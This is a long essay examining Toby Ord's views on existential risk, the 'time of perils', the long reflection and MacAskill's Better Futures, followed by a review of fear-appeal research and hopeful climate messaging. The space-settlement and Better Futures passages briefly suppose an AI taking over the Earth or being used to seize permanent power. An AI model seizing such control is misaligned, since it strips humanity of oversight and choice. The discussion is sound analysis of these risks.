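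Ord and Sagan hope that humanity will grow wiser. Thorstad complains that neither says much about how this would happen, so he tries to work it out himself. One possibility he considers is unity. A country with 5% of the world's people has a reason to neglect global dangers, since 95% of the benefit of preventing them goes to foreigners. If the world acted as one, that country would care up to 20 times as much. Thorstad thinks this is far too little, but he is comparing how much a government cares about a danger with how much it reduces that danger. A government that cares 20 times as much might reduce the danger by much more than a factor of 20, or by much less. His argument about patience is stronger. Some governments have appointed commissioners to protect future generations, but voters may remove any government that is much more patient than they are.

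Economic growth might also reduce the risk. Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2020 that as people get richer, they gain less from each extra purchase and have more to lose, so they should spend more on safety. In his model, the risk rises at first and then falls towards zero. Thorstad counts this among the best arguments for the time of perils, but he has two objections. First, the danger in the model comes from consumption, whereas people who worry about engineered pandemics and AI think it comes from new technology. Safety technology can be dangerous too, and Ord himself opposes research on deflecting asteroids because the same methods could steer one towards Earth. Second, the model assumes that societies spend their money in the best possible way, but safety benefits everyone, so each country would rather let others pay for it.

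People might settle other planets so that no single disaster could reach them all. This would help with asteroids and supervolcanoes, but Ord puts the total natural risk at about one in 10,000 this century, so removing it would hardly change his one-in-six total for all existential risks. Thorstad doubts that an AI able to take over the Earth would fail against a few colonists on Mars. Settlements many light years apart might be safer, but would take thousands of years to build. In *Space settlement and the time of perils*, Rendall (2024) disputes Thorstad's treatment of space but shares the worry that humanity will need "a real game-changer" to survive in the long run.

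Thorstad says in a footnote that advanced AI might end the time of perils by putting one authority in charge of the whole world, but he leaves the question out as too large for his article. This is a serious gap, since many people who think the danger will pass soon expect AI to be the reason. In the abstract of the 2022 version, Thorstad called the time of perils hypothesis "probably false", but in the published article he concluded more cautiously that the arguments for it are inconclusive.

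The philosopher William MacAskill, who helped Ord start effective altruism, raised another reason for suspicion. If humanity might last a million centuries, it would be a remarkable coincidence for ours to be the most important. In a discussion with Wiblin and colleagues, Ord replied that people should not spread their expectations evenly over such a long period. Because an early extinction rules out any later one, he argued, the early centuries deserve more of the probability. About 5% of all the people who have ever lived are alive now, which led him to a starting estimate near one in 20.

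Ord admitted that his method gives strange results when applied to the past. Taken literally, it implies that the most important time has almost certainly passed, which he doesn't believe. So a reader has reason to doubt both the claim that this century is probably special and the claim that it almost certainly isn't.

Someone who thinks the risk is unlikely to fall may as well act as though it will, because if it stays high, nothing people do will save much of the future. Wiblin made this argument in the interview, and Ord said that it could well be right but was not central to his book. In a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, Thorstad granted that even a one-in-a-million chance of a strong enough time of perils gives enormous value to reducing existential risk on many assumptions. For example, if there is a one-in-a-million chance that the risk will fall to one in ten billion per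 century, that chance alone makes removing this century's one-in-six risk worth 1,667v, the same as if the risk were certain to fall to one in 10,000.

Thorstad replies that critics of longtermism don't need to refute it all at once and can make progress by "shedding zeroes" from its estimates. Betting on an unlikely happy ending, after giving up on a likely one, also creates a problem for Ord because it returns to the argument he had wanted to avoid, which relies on a tiny chance of saving a vast number of people.

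### Whether humanity could stop to think

In Ord's plan, the long reflection begins once humanity reaches safety. Hanson (2021), in *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea*, collects supporters' proposals for how long it would last, which range from centuries to millions of years. In one version from MacAskill, ten billion people spend 10,000 years debating what is really of value before they do anything they can't undo.

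Stocker argues in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection* that humanity could never reach safety without first making some of the permanent decisions that the reflection is supposed to consider. To remove the danger of nuclear war for good, people might need a world government, or one power with a monopoly on nuclear weapons, and whether to create either is such a decision. Stocker raises the same objection to MacAskill's suggestion that people might improve their own intelligence before they begin the reflection. By the time humanity was safe enough to consider whether to change human nature, it might already have changed it.

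Stocker also doubts that the reflection could last. If the first group to settle the galaxy can claim it, each group has a reason to leave early. Each also knows that the others have this reason, which makes waiting even less attractive. Only a very powerful authority could stop groups from leaving. He considers a solution in which a huge computer finishes the reflection in days, but people would still have to decide how to build it and what to ask it, and they could make an irreversible mistake in doing so.

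Hanson, an economist, thinks the trouble starts with much smaller decisions. When millions of people change how they work, marry and bring up children, the combined effects can within a few decades change society so deeply that the change would be impractical to reverse. A reflection that prevented irreversible change would have to prevent this too. That would take far more control over people's lives than preventing nuclear war or a pandemic, and Hanson says it really would be a world government.

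He also worries that the reflection might never end. After centuries of calm discussion, people could come to see an unchanging society as ideal. If ending the reflection required near-unanimous agreement, a small group could prolong it for ever. That could be an existential catastrophe by Ord's own definition, because humanity would be stuck in a poor future.

Supporters can reply that the reflection need not forbid ordinary change. It could allow anything that people's descendants might be able to reverse, even with great effort, and rule out only a few steps, such as handing all power to an AI or sending out spacecraft that nobody could recall. This version is much less oppressive, but the rule is hard to apply. With enough effort, people could reverse almost anything short of extinction, so someone would have to decide how much effort is too much.

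A quiet society might also be bad at thinking. *The long reflection as the great stagnation*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that ideas improve partly through competition, and that competition would decline without war, population growth or expansion into space. Its author also thinks philosophers benefit from living among engineers, who give a society the habit of following a chain of logic. Stocker makes a similar point about Thucydides, whose history of the Peloponnesian War came from the pressures of that war but has lasted for more than 2,000 years.

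Koehler raised a simpler worry with Wiblin and colleagues. The largest public conversation today is politics, which is tribal and often dishonest, and a conversation about the whole future might be no better. Ord agreed that today's political debate falls far short of what the reflection would need, and that people might fight over the outcome. But he pointed out that philosophers and novelists already discuss the ideal future, and that nobody is fighting over it yet because nobody can build it. He hopes they can use this quiet period to make progress. His reply is reasonable, but it suggests that the best time for reflection may be before humanity has the power to act on its conclusions, which is earlier than Ord places most of it.

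Ord has since described the long reflection in a way that answers Hanson better. In *The Long (Self-)Correction*, an online essay, Wei Dai objected that the long reflection makes it sound as though people merely need more time to think. Dai believes humans have deeper faults: they are bad at philosophy and don't realise it, they care a great deal about status, and clever arguments easily mislead them. He hopes humanity can slowly correct these faults, as it seems to have done in the past, provided nobody gains the power to stop the process.

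Ord replied to the essay that this was close to what he had always meant. Over thousands of years, people have improved their morals through a "very messy process" of philosophy, politics, civil society and religion, and he wants them to continue it. He was wary of making the reflection too formal, because it could then get stuck.

A continuing argument of this kind doesn't require the world to stop changing, and humanity already knows how to argue this way. It is also a more modest promise than 10,000 years of calm. But it doesn't resolve a difficulty raised by Dai, who thinks humanity can be secure only after it has largely corrected its faults, because flawed people could end their reflection too early or reach terrible conclusions. Ord puts security before reflection. If Dai is right, people can't finish making humanity secure before they start reflecting, and will have to correct many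 of their faults while they are still in danger.

Some disagreements may have no solution. Stocker draws on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who held that genuine values can conflict. Athens and Sparta each achieved something good that the other could not, and no amount of thought would combine them into one perfect city. Ord can accept this, since he would settle for a good compromise. But then the reflection would end in a bargain that depended on who had the most power at the time.

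### Whether the ideal future can wait

Ord tells his readers that avoiding catastrophe is the task of our time and that the rest can wait. MacAskill now disagrees that the rest can wait. In *Better Futures* (2025), a series of essays for the research organisation Forethought, he argues that making a good future better may matter as much as making sure there is one.

His argument uses a model with two quantities, which MacAskill (2026) explains more fully in a companion essay, *Supplement*. "Surviving" is the chance of avoiding an existential catastrophe this century. "Flourishing" is how good the future will be on average if we avoid one, as a share of the best humanity could feasibly achieve. The value of the future is roughly the product of the two.

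Suppose that humanity has an 80% chance of surviving, and that if it survives it will achieve only 10% of what it could. The expected value of the future is then 8% of the best possible. Removing all the risk would raise this to 10%, a gain of two percentage points. Leaving the risk unchanged but ensuring that survivors achieved everything possible would raise it to 80%, a gain of 72 points, which is 36 times as large. Even raising what survivors achieve from 10% to 12.5% of their potential would add as much value as ending all existential risk.

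MacAskill says these figures are close to his own views. The first resembles many forecasters' estimates. The second is much harder to judge, because nobody knows what the best possible future would be like, let alone how much of it people will achieve. In an essay with Fin Moorhouse, he defends the low figure by arguing that only a small share of possible futures would be close to the best one. People who imagine utopia usually picture a society like their own with its worst faults removed. MacAskill suspects this would be a tiny improvement compared with what is possible.

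Ord offered readers just that kind of future as a lower bound. If MacAskill is right, a humanity satisfied with it would miss nearly all the value it could have achieved. Ord relies on the long reflection to prevent this.

MacAskill gives another reason to think bare survival is worth less than it seems. A world that needs rescuing at the last moment is probably badly run, so its future after the rescue is likely to be worse than average. Humanity got through the Cuban missile crisis partly by luck, for example, and the governments that had built the weapons kept them.

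The main weakness of MacAskill's case, and by his own account the strongest argument against it, is that people may not be able to do much about flourishing. He therefore claims only that the two kinds of work are in the same range of importance. His proposals include preventing anyone from using AI to seize permanent power, slowing the growth of AI's abilities, agreeing in advance on who may settle space, and deciding what rights digital beings should have. He thinks people will soon face some of these choices, and that their effects may last a very long time. Ord's advice to leave such questions to later generations assumes that those generations will still be free to answer them.

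MacAskill proposes "viatopia" instead of a fixed ideal. It is a state from which society can steer towards a very good future without yet knowing what that future looks like. Existential risk would be very low, people would hold many different moral views, many futures would still be open, and society would make its major decisions thoughtfully. He treats the long reflection as one possible version of viatopia. Viatopia doesn't require anyone to stop change for 10,000 years, so it avoids what Hanson fears most. But for now it is mostly a list of good qualities, and MacAskill says little in the essays about how to reach it.

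### Whose potential, and at whose expense

The more weight these arguments give to the future, the more it matters who defines that future. In 2021 the researchers Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp objected that a small, unrepresentative group had built the study of existential risk around its own techno-utopian ideals. They wanted far more people to have a say in which risks matter and what kind of future to aim for.

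The word "potential" does carry some of those ideals. If everyone agreed to live simply and peacefully on Earth and permanently gave up the means to leave it, their descendants might be content for a million years. Some people would call that future a success, but by Ord's measure humanity would have lost nearly all of its potential, because he finds most of it in longer lifetimes for the species, other stars and better kinds of experience.

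Ord tries hard to leave open what future humanity should choose. He told Fitch that humanity is "pluripotent", like a seed that could grow in many ways. People might choose a single shared future, or they might settle millions of worlds and let each go its own way. He also denied that only humans matter. In his view, they have a special role because they alone on Earth can reason about what is right, and so can look after other species. This answers the charge that he is imposing one utopia on everybody, but it doesn't fully answer Cremer and Kemp, because a few philosophers still decided that humanity should want to keep as many options open as possible.

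Émile Torres, a former supporter of longtermism who has written about the history of the field, argued that people who believe in a future of almost unlimited value could come to excuse terrible harm in the present, as believers in other utopias have.

If existential risk is about to fall to one in 10,000 per century, then cutting this century's risk by one percentage point is worth 100v, or 10,000 years of human life. A ruler who believed that could use it to justify a war, or permanent surveillance of everyone on Earth. The ruler would not need to be sure the war would help, because even a 1% chance that it would achieve that reduction would be worth a century of human life.

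Longtermism could also do less dramatic harm. Thorstad notes that it has already drawn donations away from global health and poverty. Stocker estimates that the long reflection would require around 500 generations to give up new technologies and other gains for the sake of people they would never meet. He quotes the Russian radical Alexander Herzen, who asked after the failed revolutions of 1848 whether living people should be condemned to hold up a floor "for others some day to dance on".

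Ord and MacAskill reject these conclusions. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that he makes "no claim that people should stop working on short-term ways of helping people". MacAskill writes that good outcomes are only one part of morality, that people have special duties to those alive now, and that nobody should pursue the best future by any means. He says that his essays follow abstract arguments where they lead, but that he would stick with common sense if those arguments recommended something harmful. He also thinks that committing to one vision of the ideal future today would be "a great mistake".

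Those limits are sensible, and anyone who accepts them has no excuse for the ruler's war. But they are moral beliefs of Ord and MacAskill's that don't follow from the calculation, so a person could accept their numbers without accepting the limits. A speaker who describes the vast future to a large audience therefore has good reason to describe the limits too.

Doubts about the time of perils reduce both this danger and the urgency. If the risk stays at one in six every century, cutting it by one percentage point this century is worth only 0.06v, or about six years of humanity's existence. That might still justify an expensive treaty or a vaccine programme, but it would be a very weak justification for a war.

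## What research on fear appeals has found

Ord relied on his own judgement about what would move readers or put them off. Psychologists have been running experiments on frightening messages since the early 1950s, mostly about everyday dangers such as smoking, disease and bad driving. Their work is relevant to a common objection to doom messaging, that frightened people stop listening.

### From a dental lecture to protection motivation

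In 1953 the psychologists Irving Janis and Seymour Feshbach published an experiment in which high-school students heard one of three illustrated lectures on dental hygiene. The advice was the same in all three, but one dwelt on rotten teeth and diseased gums while another barely mentioned them. The more frightening the lecture, the less the students followed the advice.

Janis and Feshbach thought that anxious listeners defend themselves in several ways, which *Appeal to fear in health care* describes. Some stop paying attention, and some become hostile to the speaker and reject the arguments. Others later avoid the subject by forgetting the message or playing down the danger.

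In a 1954 follow-up paper, Janis and Feshbach separated the anxious students from the calmer ones. Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues (2015), in *Appealing to Fear*, later put the results from both groups on a common scale. The frightening lecture did worse than the mild one in both groups, but the gap was about five times as large among the anxious students. Results like these led to the "curvilinear" hypothesis that moderate fear persuades best and strong fear drives people away.

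In 1970 the psychologist Howard Leventhal proposed that frightened people can respond by dealing with the danger or with the unpleasant feeling. From 1975 onwards, Ronald Rogers developed protection motivation theory, in which people make two judgements. They judge the threat by how bad it is and how likely it is to affect them. They also judge whether they can cope, which depends on whether the recommended action works and whether they can carry it out. *Threat, efficacy, and the ambivalent role of COVID-19 news* traces this history and describes both judgements.

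Rogers expected people to protect themselves when both judgements favoured it. A smoker who fears cancer and believes that quitting would prevent it may still smoke because, after three failed attempts, they don't believe they can quit.

### Witte's model, step by step

In 1992 the communication researcher Kim Witte combined Leventhal's and Rogers's ideas in the extended parallel process model. *Efficacy and Threat Language in PFAS Messaging* applies it to PFAS, a family of long-lasting industrial chemicals that can get into drinking water. Suppose a household receives a leaflet about them:

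1. The reader judges the threat. Someone who doubts that PFAS are harmful sees little severity. Someone who thinks the chemicals are harmful, but only in other towns' water, sees little susceptibility. Either reader will probably throw the leaflet away.
2. A reader who does feel threatened becomes afraid and looks for a response. They ask whether a filter would remove the chemicals and whether they could buy and fit one.
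3. If the answer to both questions is yes, the reader controls the danger by getting a filter. If either answer is no, the reader controls the fear instead, perhaps by avoiding news about water or deciding that the scientists exaggerate.

*Threat appeals reduce impulsive decision making associated with texting while driving* gives another example of fear control, in which a driver copes with a frightening message by deciding they can text safely.

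In Witte's model, more fear pushes readers towards action if they are confident they can deal with the threat, and towards denial if they are not. This is the main theoretical reason to expect a frightening message without a remedy to backfire.

Psychologists call the beliefs that matter in the second step "efficacy":

- Response efficacy is the belief that an action would work. One experimental message told readers that a vaccine was the most effective way to prevent tetanus.
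- Self-efficacy is a person's belief that they can carry out the action. A message about cyber-attacks told readers how easily they could reduce the danger by logging out and choosing secure passwords.
- Collective efficacy is the belief that a group can carry out an action together. Residents might believe that their town could build a water-treatment plant, though none of them could build it alone.

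Witte's model covers response efficacy and self-efficacy. Collective efficacy matters more for dangers like nuclear war, which no individual can remove, but the large reviews of fear appeals did not examine it separately.

### The average effect of a frightening message

Meta-analyses of fear appeals combine the results of many studies and report an effect size called d. To calculate d, researchers subtract the comparison group's average score from the average score of people who saw the more frightening message, then divide the result by the standard deviation (a measure of how much people's scores vary). If people rate their intention to get a vaccine on a seven-point scale and their ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5, a d of 0.29 is a difference of about 0.4 points.

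Tannenbaum and colleagues estimated the average effect of fear appeals by combining 248 samples with 27,372 participants in all. The comparison groups saw no message, a neutral one or a less frightening one. For each sample, they averaged the available measures of attitudes, intentions and behaviour. The true average effect probably lies between 0.22 and 0.35.

The average effect (d = 0.29) is small but could matter in a large campaign. If 20% of the comparison group took the recommended action, about 30% of the frightened group would, by the conversion formula that Tannenbaum and colleagues used. Their co-author Dolores Albarracín warned in PsyPost's *Fear-based appeals effective at changing attitudes and behaviors after all* (2015) that fear appeals were not a cure-all because the effect was small. She also said that a fear appeal more than doubles the probability of change, but the average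 effect is too small for that.

Making a frightening message more frightening seems to add little. Across 21 samples with at least three levels of fear, Tannenbaum and colleagues found almost no difference between the high and moderate levels (d = −0.05). This contradicts the curvilinear hypothesis, which predicts that the highest level will do clearly worse. But the estimate is so imprecise that the true difference could be anywhere from −0.34 to 0.24.

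Most experiments on fear appeals compare one group of people with another. A few researchers have instead followed how each person's response changes as their fear rises, and they found that persuasion first increased and then declined. Beyond some point, more fear could therefore make a person less willing to act, even if the more frightened group is more persuaded on average.

### How much efficacy adds

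Before the larger reviews appeared, Witte tested her model with Mike Allen in *A meta-analysis of fear appeals* (2000). They found that strong fear appeals persuaded more than weak ones. Strong fear combined with high efficacy changed behaviour the most, while strong fear combined with low efficacy produced the most defensive reactions. The separate effects of efficacy were modest. For example, statements that the remedy worked had an effect size of 0.34 on intentions in 24 studies and 0.26 on behaviour in 12.

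Peters, Ruiter and Kok (2013), in *Threatening communication*, applied a stricter test, accepting only experiments that varied threat and efficacy independently and then measured what people did. Such an experiment needs at least four groups, which get a strong threat with a convincing remedy, the threat alone, the remedy alone, or neither. Only six studies qualified, and in those the threat changed behaviour only when efficacy was high.

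Bigsby and Albarracín (2022), in *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, again covered a broad collection of studies, but counted only intentions and behaviour as outcomes. They also separated statements that the remedy works from statements that the audience can carry it out. The table shows the effect of a more frightening message in each meta-analysis, depending on what the audience heard about the remedy.

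| Meta-analysis | Evidence | Effect of fear with efficacy | Effect of fear without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peters and colleagues | 6 studies | 0.31 | No significant effect |
| Tannenbaum and colleagues | 248 samples, 27,372 people | 0.43 | 0.21 |
| Bigsby and Albarracín | 158 comparisons, 19,736 people | 0.35 (response efficacy) | 0.18 |

If 20% of people would act anyway, the figures from Tannenbaum and colleagues imply that a frightening message raises that share to about 27% without an efficacy statement and 35% with one. The last two rows of the table are not independent, because Bigsby and Albarracín reused more than half of the studies in the earlier collection.

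Once a message is frightening, offering a good remedy may do more than the fear itself. Peters and colleagues estimated the effect of higher efficacy at 0.71 when the threat was high. Bigsby and Albarracín found a similar effect, 0.79, in 19 comparisons where everyone saw a frightening message but only some people were told they could do something about it. Some of the others were told that the action was difficult or ineffective, so 0.79 is probably larger than the benefit of simply adding a remedy.

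Peters and colleagues also found that efficacy had no effect when the threat was low, presumably because people ignore remedies for things that don't worry them. If that holds for existential risk, a cheerful talk about what humanity can achieve would get people to act only if it also convinced them of the danger.

### Whether fear backfires

Fear appeals do not generally backfire. Tannenbaum and colleagues looked for types of message, behaviour and audience for which fear appeals reliably did harm, and found none. Even messages without an efficacy statement had a positive effect on average.

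Bigsby and Albarracín included some messages that cast doubt on the remedy, such as a warning that people could catch HIV even while using a condom. Fear still had a positive average effect of 0.23 in these messages. When messages told people that the action would be hard, the average was 0.09, which is too close to zero to tell whether fear helped or hurt. These averages come from only 17 and 10 comparisons, partly because researchers consider it unethical to undermine people's confidence in something that could protect them.

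In roughly 70 of the 248 samples that Tannenbaum and colleagues collected, the group that saw the more frightening message did worse than the comparison group. Many of these samples were small, so chance explains some of the results, but the effects across all 248 samples varied much more than chance alone would produce.

One of the failures fits Witte's model very well. In an experiment published in 2000, Smalec and Klingle tried to persuade people with bulimia to seek help. Some participants read that seeking help would be easy because they only had to talk to someone who was there to help. Others read that it would probably be hard to admit the problem to a stranger. A stronger threat made the encouraged group much more likely to seek help (d = 1.40) and the discouraged group less likely (d = −0.60). Each estimate is based on only 22 people, so the sizes of these effects are very uncertain.

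Other experiments don't fit the model. In the tetanus experiment, the frightening message worked about equally well with or without a statement about efficacy. So the model is a good reason to include a remedy, but it doesn't reliably predict what happens when a message lacks one.

### Why the researchers still disagree

*Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* traces scholarly debate over fear appeals back to at least 1969. It also reports that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention favours them, while the Drug Free Action Alliance considers them ineffective.

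The argument resumed when Kok, Peters and colleagues (2018), in *Ignoring theory and misinterpreting evidence*, concluded that the research does not support positive effects of fear appeals. Malouff (2018), in *What constitutes evidence that fear appeals have positive effects on health behaviour*, summarised their case as two claims, that no convincing experiment shows fear works on people who doubt they can change, and that smokers doubt they can change. If both claims are true, smokers are among the people least likely to be helped by frightening pictures on cigarette packets.

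Much of the disagreement is about which studies to count. Kok's group trusts experiments that vary both threat and efficacy and measure behaviour. These test the theory properly, but there are so few that they could easily miss a small effect. Albarracín's group includes many more studies, so its averages are more precise, but most of those studies measured what people thought or planned to do, which may not match what they did.

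The two groups also mean different things by "without efficacy". Tannenbaum and colleagues checked whether each message contained a statement about efficacy, but people may feel able to act without being told they can. Most people already know they can take a taxi instead of driving drunk, so a gruesome film of a crash can work without mentioning taxis. The average of 0.21 therefore comes partly from people who had a remedy in mind, and it doesn't show that fear works on people who know of none. Most people know of no remedy for a hostile AI or an engineered pandemic.

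Researchers also disagree about which kind of encouragement works best. Ruiter, Kessels and colleagues (2014), in *Sixty years of fear appeal research*, reviewed six meta-analyses and gave most weight to self-efficacy. Bigsby and Albarracín found that statements about self-efficacy had no measurable added effect, while statements that the remedy works did help. They acknowledge that the evidence on self-efficacy is poor, because researchers nearly always vary the two kinds of statement together.

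They found only one paper that had varied them separately, an experiment on exercise that Wurtele and Maddux published in 1987. It had about 40 women in each of four groups, and neither camp's theory predicts its results. The threat worked best when the message contained no efficacy statement (d = 1.42) and had no effect when the message only assured the women that they could exercise (d = −0.11).

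The two camps disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Both expect a frightening message to do little good for people who feel helpless, unless something also raises their confidence. They disagree about whether the message harms them.

More recent studies of vaccine messaging have also mostly measured what people say rather than what they do. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* is a systematic review of 54 articles, 42 of them published between 2020 and 2024. Fear appeals generally improved people's attitudes and their intention to get vaccinated. Only one study measured whether people got the vaccine, and it found that adding a fear appeal to an illustrated flipchart about tetanus made no difference.

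### Reminders of death

A warning about extinction also reminds its readers that they will die. According to terror management theory, which the psychologists Jeff Greenberg, Tom Pyszczynski and Sheldon Solomon developed in the 1980s, people control their fear of death by holding on to their self-esteem and their culture's values. When something reminds them of death, they first push the thought away, for example by disputing the facts. Once the thought has faded, they do things that make them feel valuable.

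One prediction is that someone who is proud of their tan might tan more after being warned that tanning can kill them, because looking good restores their self-esteem. A warning about death should work better when it recommends something people can be proud of, such as getting fit. It should also work better after a delay, when people have stopped pushing away thoughts of death.

Tannenbaum and colleagues tested these predictions by comparing messages that used the word "death" with messages that did not, and concluded that the data supported none of them. However, the averages differed in the direction the theory predicts. When the recommended behaviour threatened people's self-esteem, messages that mentioned death had an average effect of −0.11, compared with 0.48 for those that did not. But there were only 18 samples of the first kind and six of the second, and the ranges of uncertainty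 overlapped, so the test neither clearly supports the theory nor refutes it.

One of the best-known results in terror management theory comes from an experiment published in 1994, in which Americans who had written about their own death became more favourable towards an author who praised the United States and less favourable towards one who criticised it. Twenty-one laboratories repeated the experiment in a project called Many Labs 4, some with advice from the original researchers, but could not reproduce the effect.

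The failed replication makes the theory a poor basis for choosing how to talk about existential risk. Applied to extinction, the theory would predict that a bare warning provokes unusually strong denial, because extinction would destroy the children, nations and traditions that people hope will outlive them. It would also predict that Ord's long human future comforts people.

### Health advice and existential risk

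Of the 245 fear-appeal samples that Tannenbaum and colleagues could classify by subject, 202 concerned health. Typically, people learned of a danger to their own bodies and of something they could do about it themselves, such as quitting smoking. The person who made the effort also got most of the benefit.

Existential risk differs on each of these points. Experts disagree about the remedies. A person who writes to a politician about AI puts in all the effort of writing, but shares any benefit with everyone alive and future generations. People who do nothing would be just as safe if others succeeded.

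Dangers shared by a whole society are a closer comparison to existential risk, but there is little evidence on them, and the estimates differ. For messages about the environment or society, Tannenbaum and colleagues found an average effect of 0.24 in 13 samples. Bigsby and Albarracín, whose analysis excluded attitudes, found an effect of only 0.06 in 11 comparisons, compared with 0.55 for messages about cancer. Fear may shift people's attitudes on these subjects without much changing what they plan or do, but the estimates may also differ because the two analyses include different studies. Other researchers have tested fear directly in messages about climate change and AI.

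The researchers also tended to measure results soon after people saw the message. They did so on the same day in 194 of 244 samples, and waited longer than two weeks in only 27. The effects of fear appeals did not clearly fade in the longer studies, but someone trying to prevent a pandemic in 2050 needs supporters for decades.

Campaigns also repeat their messages, which may make them less effective. Three of the experiments collected by Tannenbaum and colleagues compared one showing of a frightening message with several, and in all three the repeated version did worse. In the clearest case, the effect fell from 0.22 after one showing to 0.06 after two and −0.10 after three. Each of these estimates rests on 30 people or fewer, so they justify studying repetition further but don't establish that campaigns wear people out.

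Experiments are also bad at detecting avoidance, the reaction that worried Janis and Feshbach most. Someone who has agreed to take part in a study will usually read a frightening leaflet to the end, but at home the same person could close the page after the headline, and no researcher would record it.

Fear appeals worked about twice as well when they recommended doing something once (an effect size of 0.43) as when they recommended a lasting change (0.21). This result may apply to messages about existential risk better than the others do. If so, fear may work better for asking the public to sign a letter than for asking them to change careers. The comparison is between different studies, though, so the one-off actions may also have been easier in other ways.

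### Three messages on Witte's grid

Witte's model sorts messages by threat and efficacy. Here are three that a reader might meet, all on engineered pandemics or the wider danger to humanity:

- A bare warning: "Somebody could soon build a virus that kills every person on Earth, including you and your children."
- A warning with a remedy: "Somebody could soon build a virus that kills every person on Earth. They would probably have to order the DNA from a company. Call your senator today and ask for a law that makes every company check its orders."
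- Ord's account: the chance of existential catastrophe this century is about one in six, the greatest risks come from human actions, and humanity can bring them under control and go on to a vast future.

All three describe a severe threat that could affect the reader. They differ in what they offer to do about it:

| Message | Would the response work? | Can one reader do it? | Can people do it together? | Witte's model predicts |
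|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare warning | No response offered | Nothing to do | Not mentioned | Fear control |
| Warning with a remedy | Probably, if the law passes | Yes, with one call | Yes, through Congress | Danger control |
| Ord's account | Yes, if humanity acts | Little for most readers | Yes, in principle | Depends on the reader |

A reader given the bare warning might say that people are always predicting the end of the world, and stop reading. The model predicts that making the virus sound more horrible would only strengthen this reaction. Average results from health research suggest a less dramatic outcome, but they include many readers who already knew a remedy.

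The warning with a remedy does best on the grid, but its remedy is political action, which differs from buying a water filter. Almost anyone can make a phone call, so self-efficacy is high. But for the call to prevent a pandemic, enough other people have to call, Congress has to pass the law, companies have to obey it, and the person who wants the virus must have no other way to make it. A reader who doubts any of these may decide that the call is pointless. Response efficacy here depends on collective efficacy, and a speaker has to argue for both.

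Ord makes a strong case for collective efficacy. He tells readers that people created the greatest risks and can therefore control them, and he points to earlier changes in morality and to institutions that humanity could build. But the group he means is usually humanity as a whole, and people may find it easier to believe in the power of a group they can join, such as a union or a local campaign.

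Ord gives readers outside the relevant fields much less to do. A biologist who finishes the book can work on preventing engineered pandemics, and a computer scientist can work on AI safety. The extended parallel process model would predict danger control for both, meaning that they act to reduce the threat. A bus driver can easily donate or talk to friends, but may reasonably wonder how much either would change a one-in-six risk. Such a reader could agree with Ord and leave the work to other people.

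Ord's description of a vast future doesn't raise efficacy either. It shows readers how much they stand to lose, which in Witte's terms makes the threat more severe. A reader could find the future among the stars magnificent and still have no idea how to protect it. A recommendation like those at the end of Ord's book, such as screening all made-to-order DNA for dangerous pathogens, would help the bus driver if it came with a way for an ordinary voter to support it.

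## Experiments with hopeful messages about climate change

Climate change resembles an existential risk more than smoking or tooth decay does, because nobody can stop it alone. Researchers have also tested many more messages about it than about engineered pandemics or AI, some of them on tens of thousands of people.

Scholars have disagreed for years about the tone of climate messages, and *Can you picture it* (Troy et al., 2025) describes the two sides. Some warn that messages about the threat alone make climate change look insurmountable and leave people feeling helpless. Others warn that people who lose sight of the threat become complacent. American news coverage has dwelt more on the harms of warming than on solutions, according to the doctoral dissertation *Communicating Hope about Societal Issues* (2019). This imbalance is known as "the hope gap".

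### The case against fear

The best-known argument against frightening people about the climate is *Fear Won't Do It* (O'Neill and Nicholson-Cole, 2009), which has more than 1,200 citations. It reports two studies of how people responded to pictures and symbols of climate change. The researchers concluded that frightening images are good at attracting attention, but fear is generally a poor way to get people personally involved.

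The two studies used interviews, discussion groups and surveys, which are good for finding out how a picture makes people feel. Someone might say that a photograph of a famine makes climate change seem important but leaves them feeling that they can do nothing about it. That is a warning sign for a campaign. But people are poor judges of what will influence them, and a person who finds a picture off-putting may still remember it when they vote. To learn whether fear works, researchers have to show a frightening picture to randomly chosen people, show the rest something else, and compare what the two groups do. The paper's methods therefore don't justify the confidence of its title.

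### Good news and complacency

*A cautionary note about messages of hope* (Hornsey and Fielding, 2016) tested whether good news about climate change would encourage people to do more. The news was that global carbon emissions had stopped growing in 2014, for the first time in 40 years. Hornsey and Fielding first surveyed 574 people and found that those who felt distressed about climate change were much more motivated to reduce emissions, while those who felt hopeful were not.

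The researchers then found that optimistic news about emissions made people see climate change as less of a risk. People who saw less risk felt less distress, and those who felt less distress were less motivated to act. For example, a reader might learn that emissions have stopped growing, decide that governments are dealing with the problem, and stop thinking about whether to drive less.

The experiment is better evidence that the good news affected distress than that distress affected motivation, because Hornsey and Fielding could randomly assign who read the good news but not who felt distressed. People who care most about the climate may be both more distressed and more motivated, without the distress causing the motivation.

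They also gave people a particular kind of hopeful message, that the problem was growing more slowly. That justified only a little reassurance, since level emissions still add as much carbon dioxide to the air as they did the year before. But a speaker can also offer hope by describing what people could do about the danger, without suggesting that it has shrunk.

Two other teams tested messages closer to that kind. In 2016 the communication researchers Lauren Feldman and P. Sol Hart published an experiment with news stories about how people could influence climate policy. In 2018 Robin Nabi and colleagues compared messages about what people would gain by acting with messages about what they would lose by not acting. Both teams attributed part of the messages' effect to hope. Some messages made people more hopeful, and more hopeful people were more willing to support climate policies or take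 political action.

These results have the same weakness as Hornsey and Fielding's, since researchers cannot randomly assign people to feel hope either. *Neither hope nor fear*, a critique written for people who protect endangered species, makes the broader objection that the case for optimistic climate messages rests largely on correlation.

Experiments can also use messages that contain both hope and pessimism, and vary only which comes last. *Climate change appeals may be more effective when they're pessimistic* (Reynolds, 2020) reports an experiment in which Brandi Morris and colleagues found that appeals with pessimistic endings could engage people more than those with optimistic endings. This is evidence against the view that a warning should always end on a hopeful note, as *The Precipice* does.

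### Four kinds of hope and doubt

Part of the disagreement arises because "hope" can refer to very different beliefs. A person may be hopeful because they have joined a campaign that is winning, or because they think God will not let the planet overheat. NAAEE's *Hope Is Important for Engaging Young People in Environmental Issues* summarises a 2012 study of young people in which the psychologist Maria Ojala had already separated constructive hope from hope based on denial.

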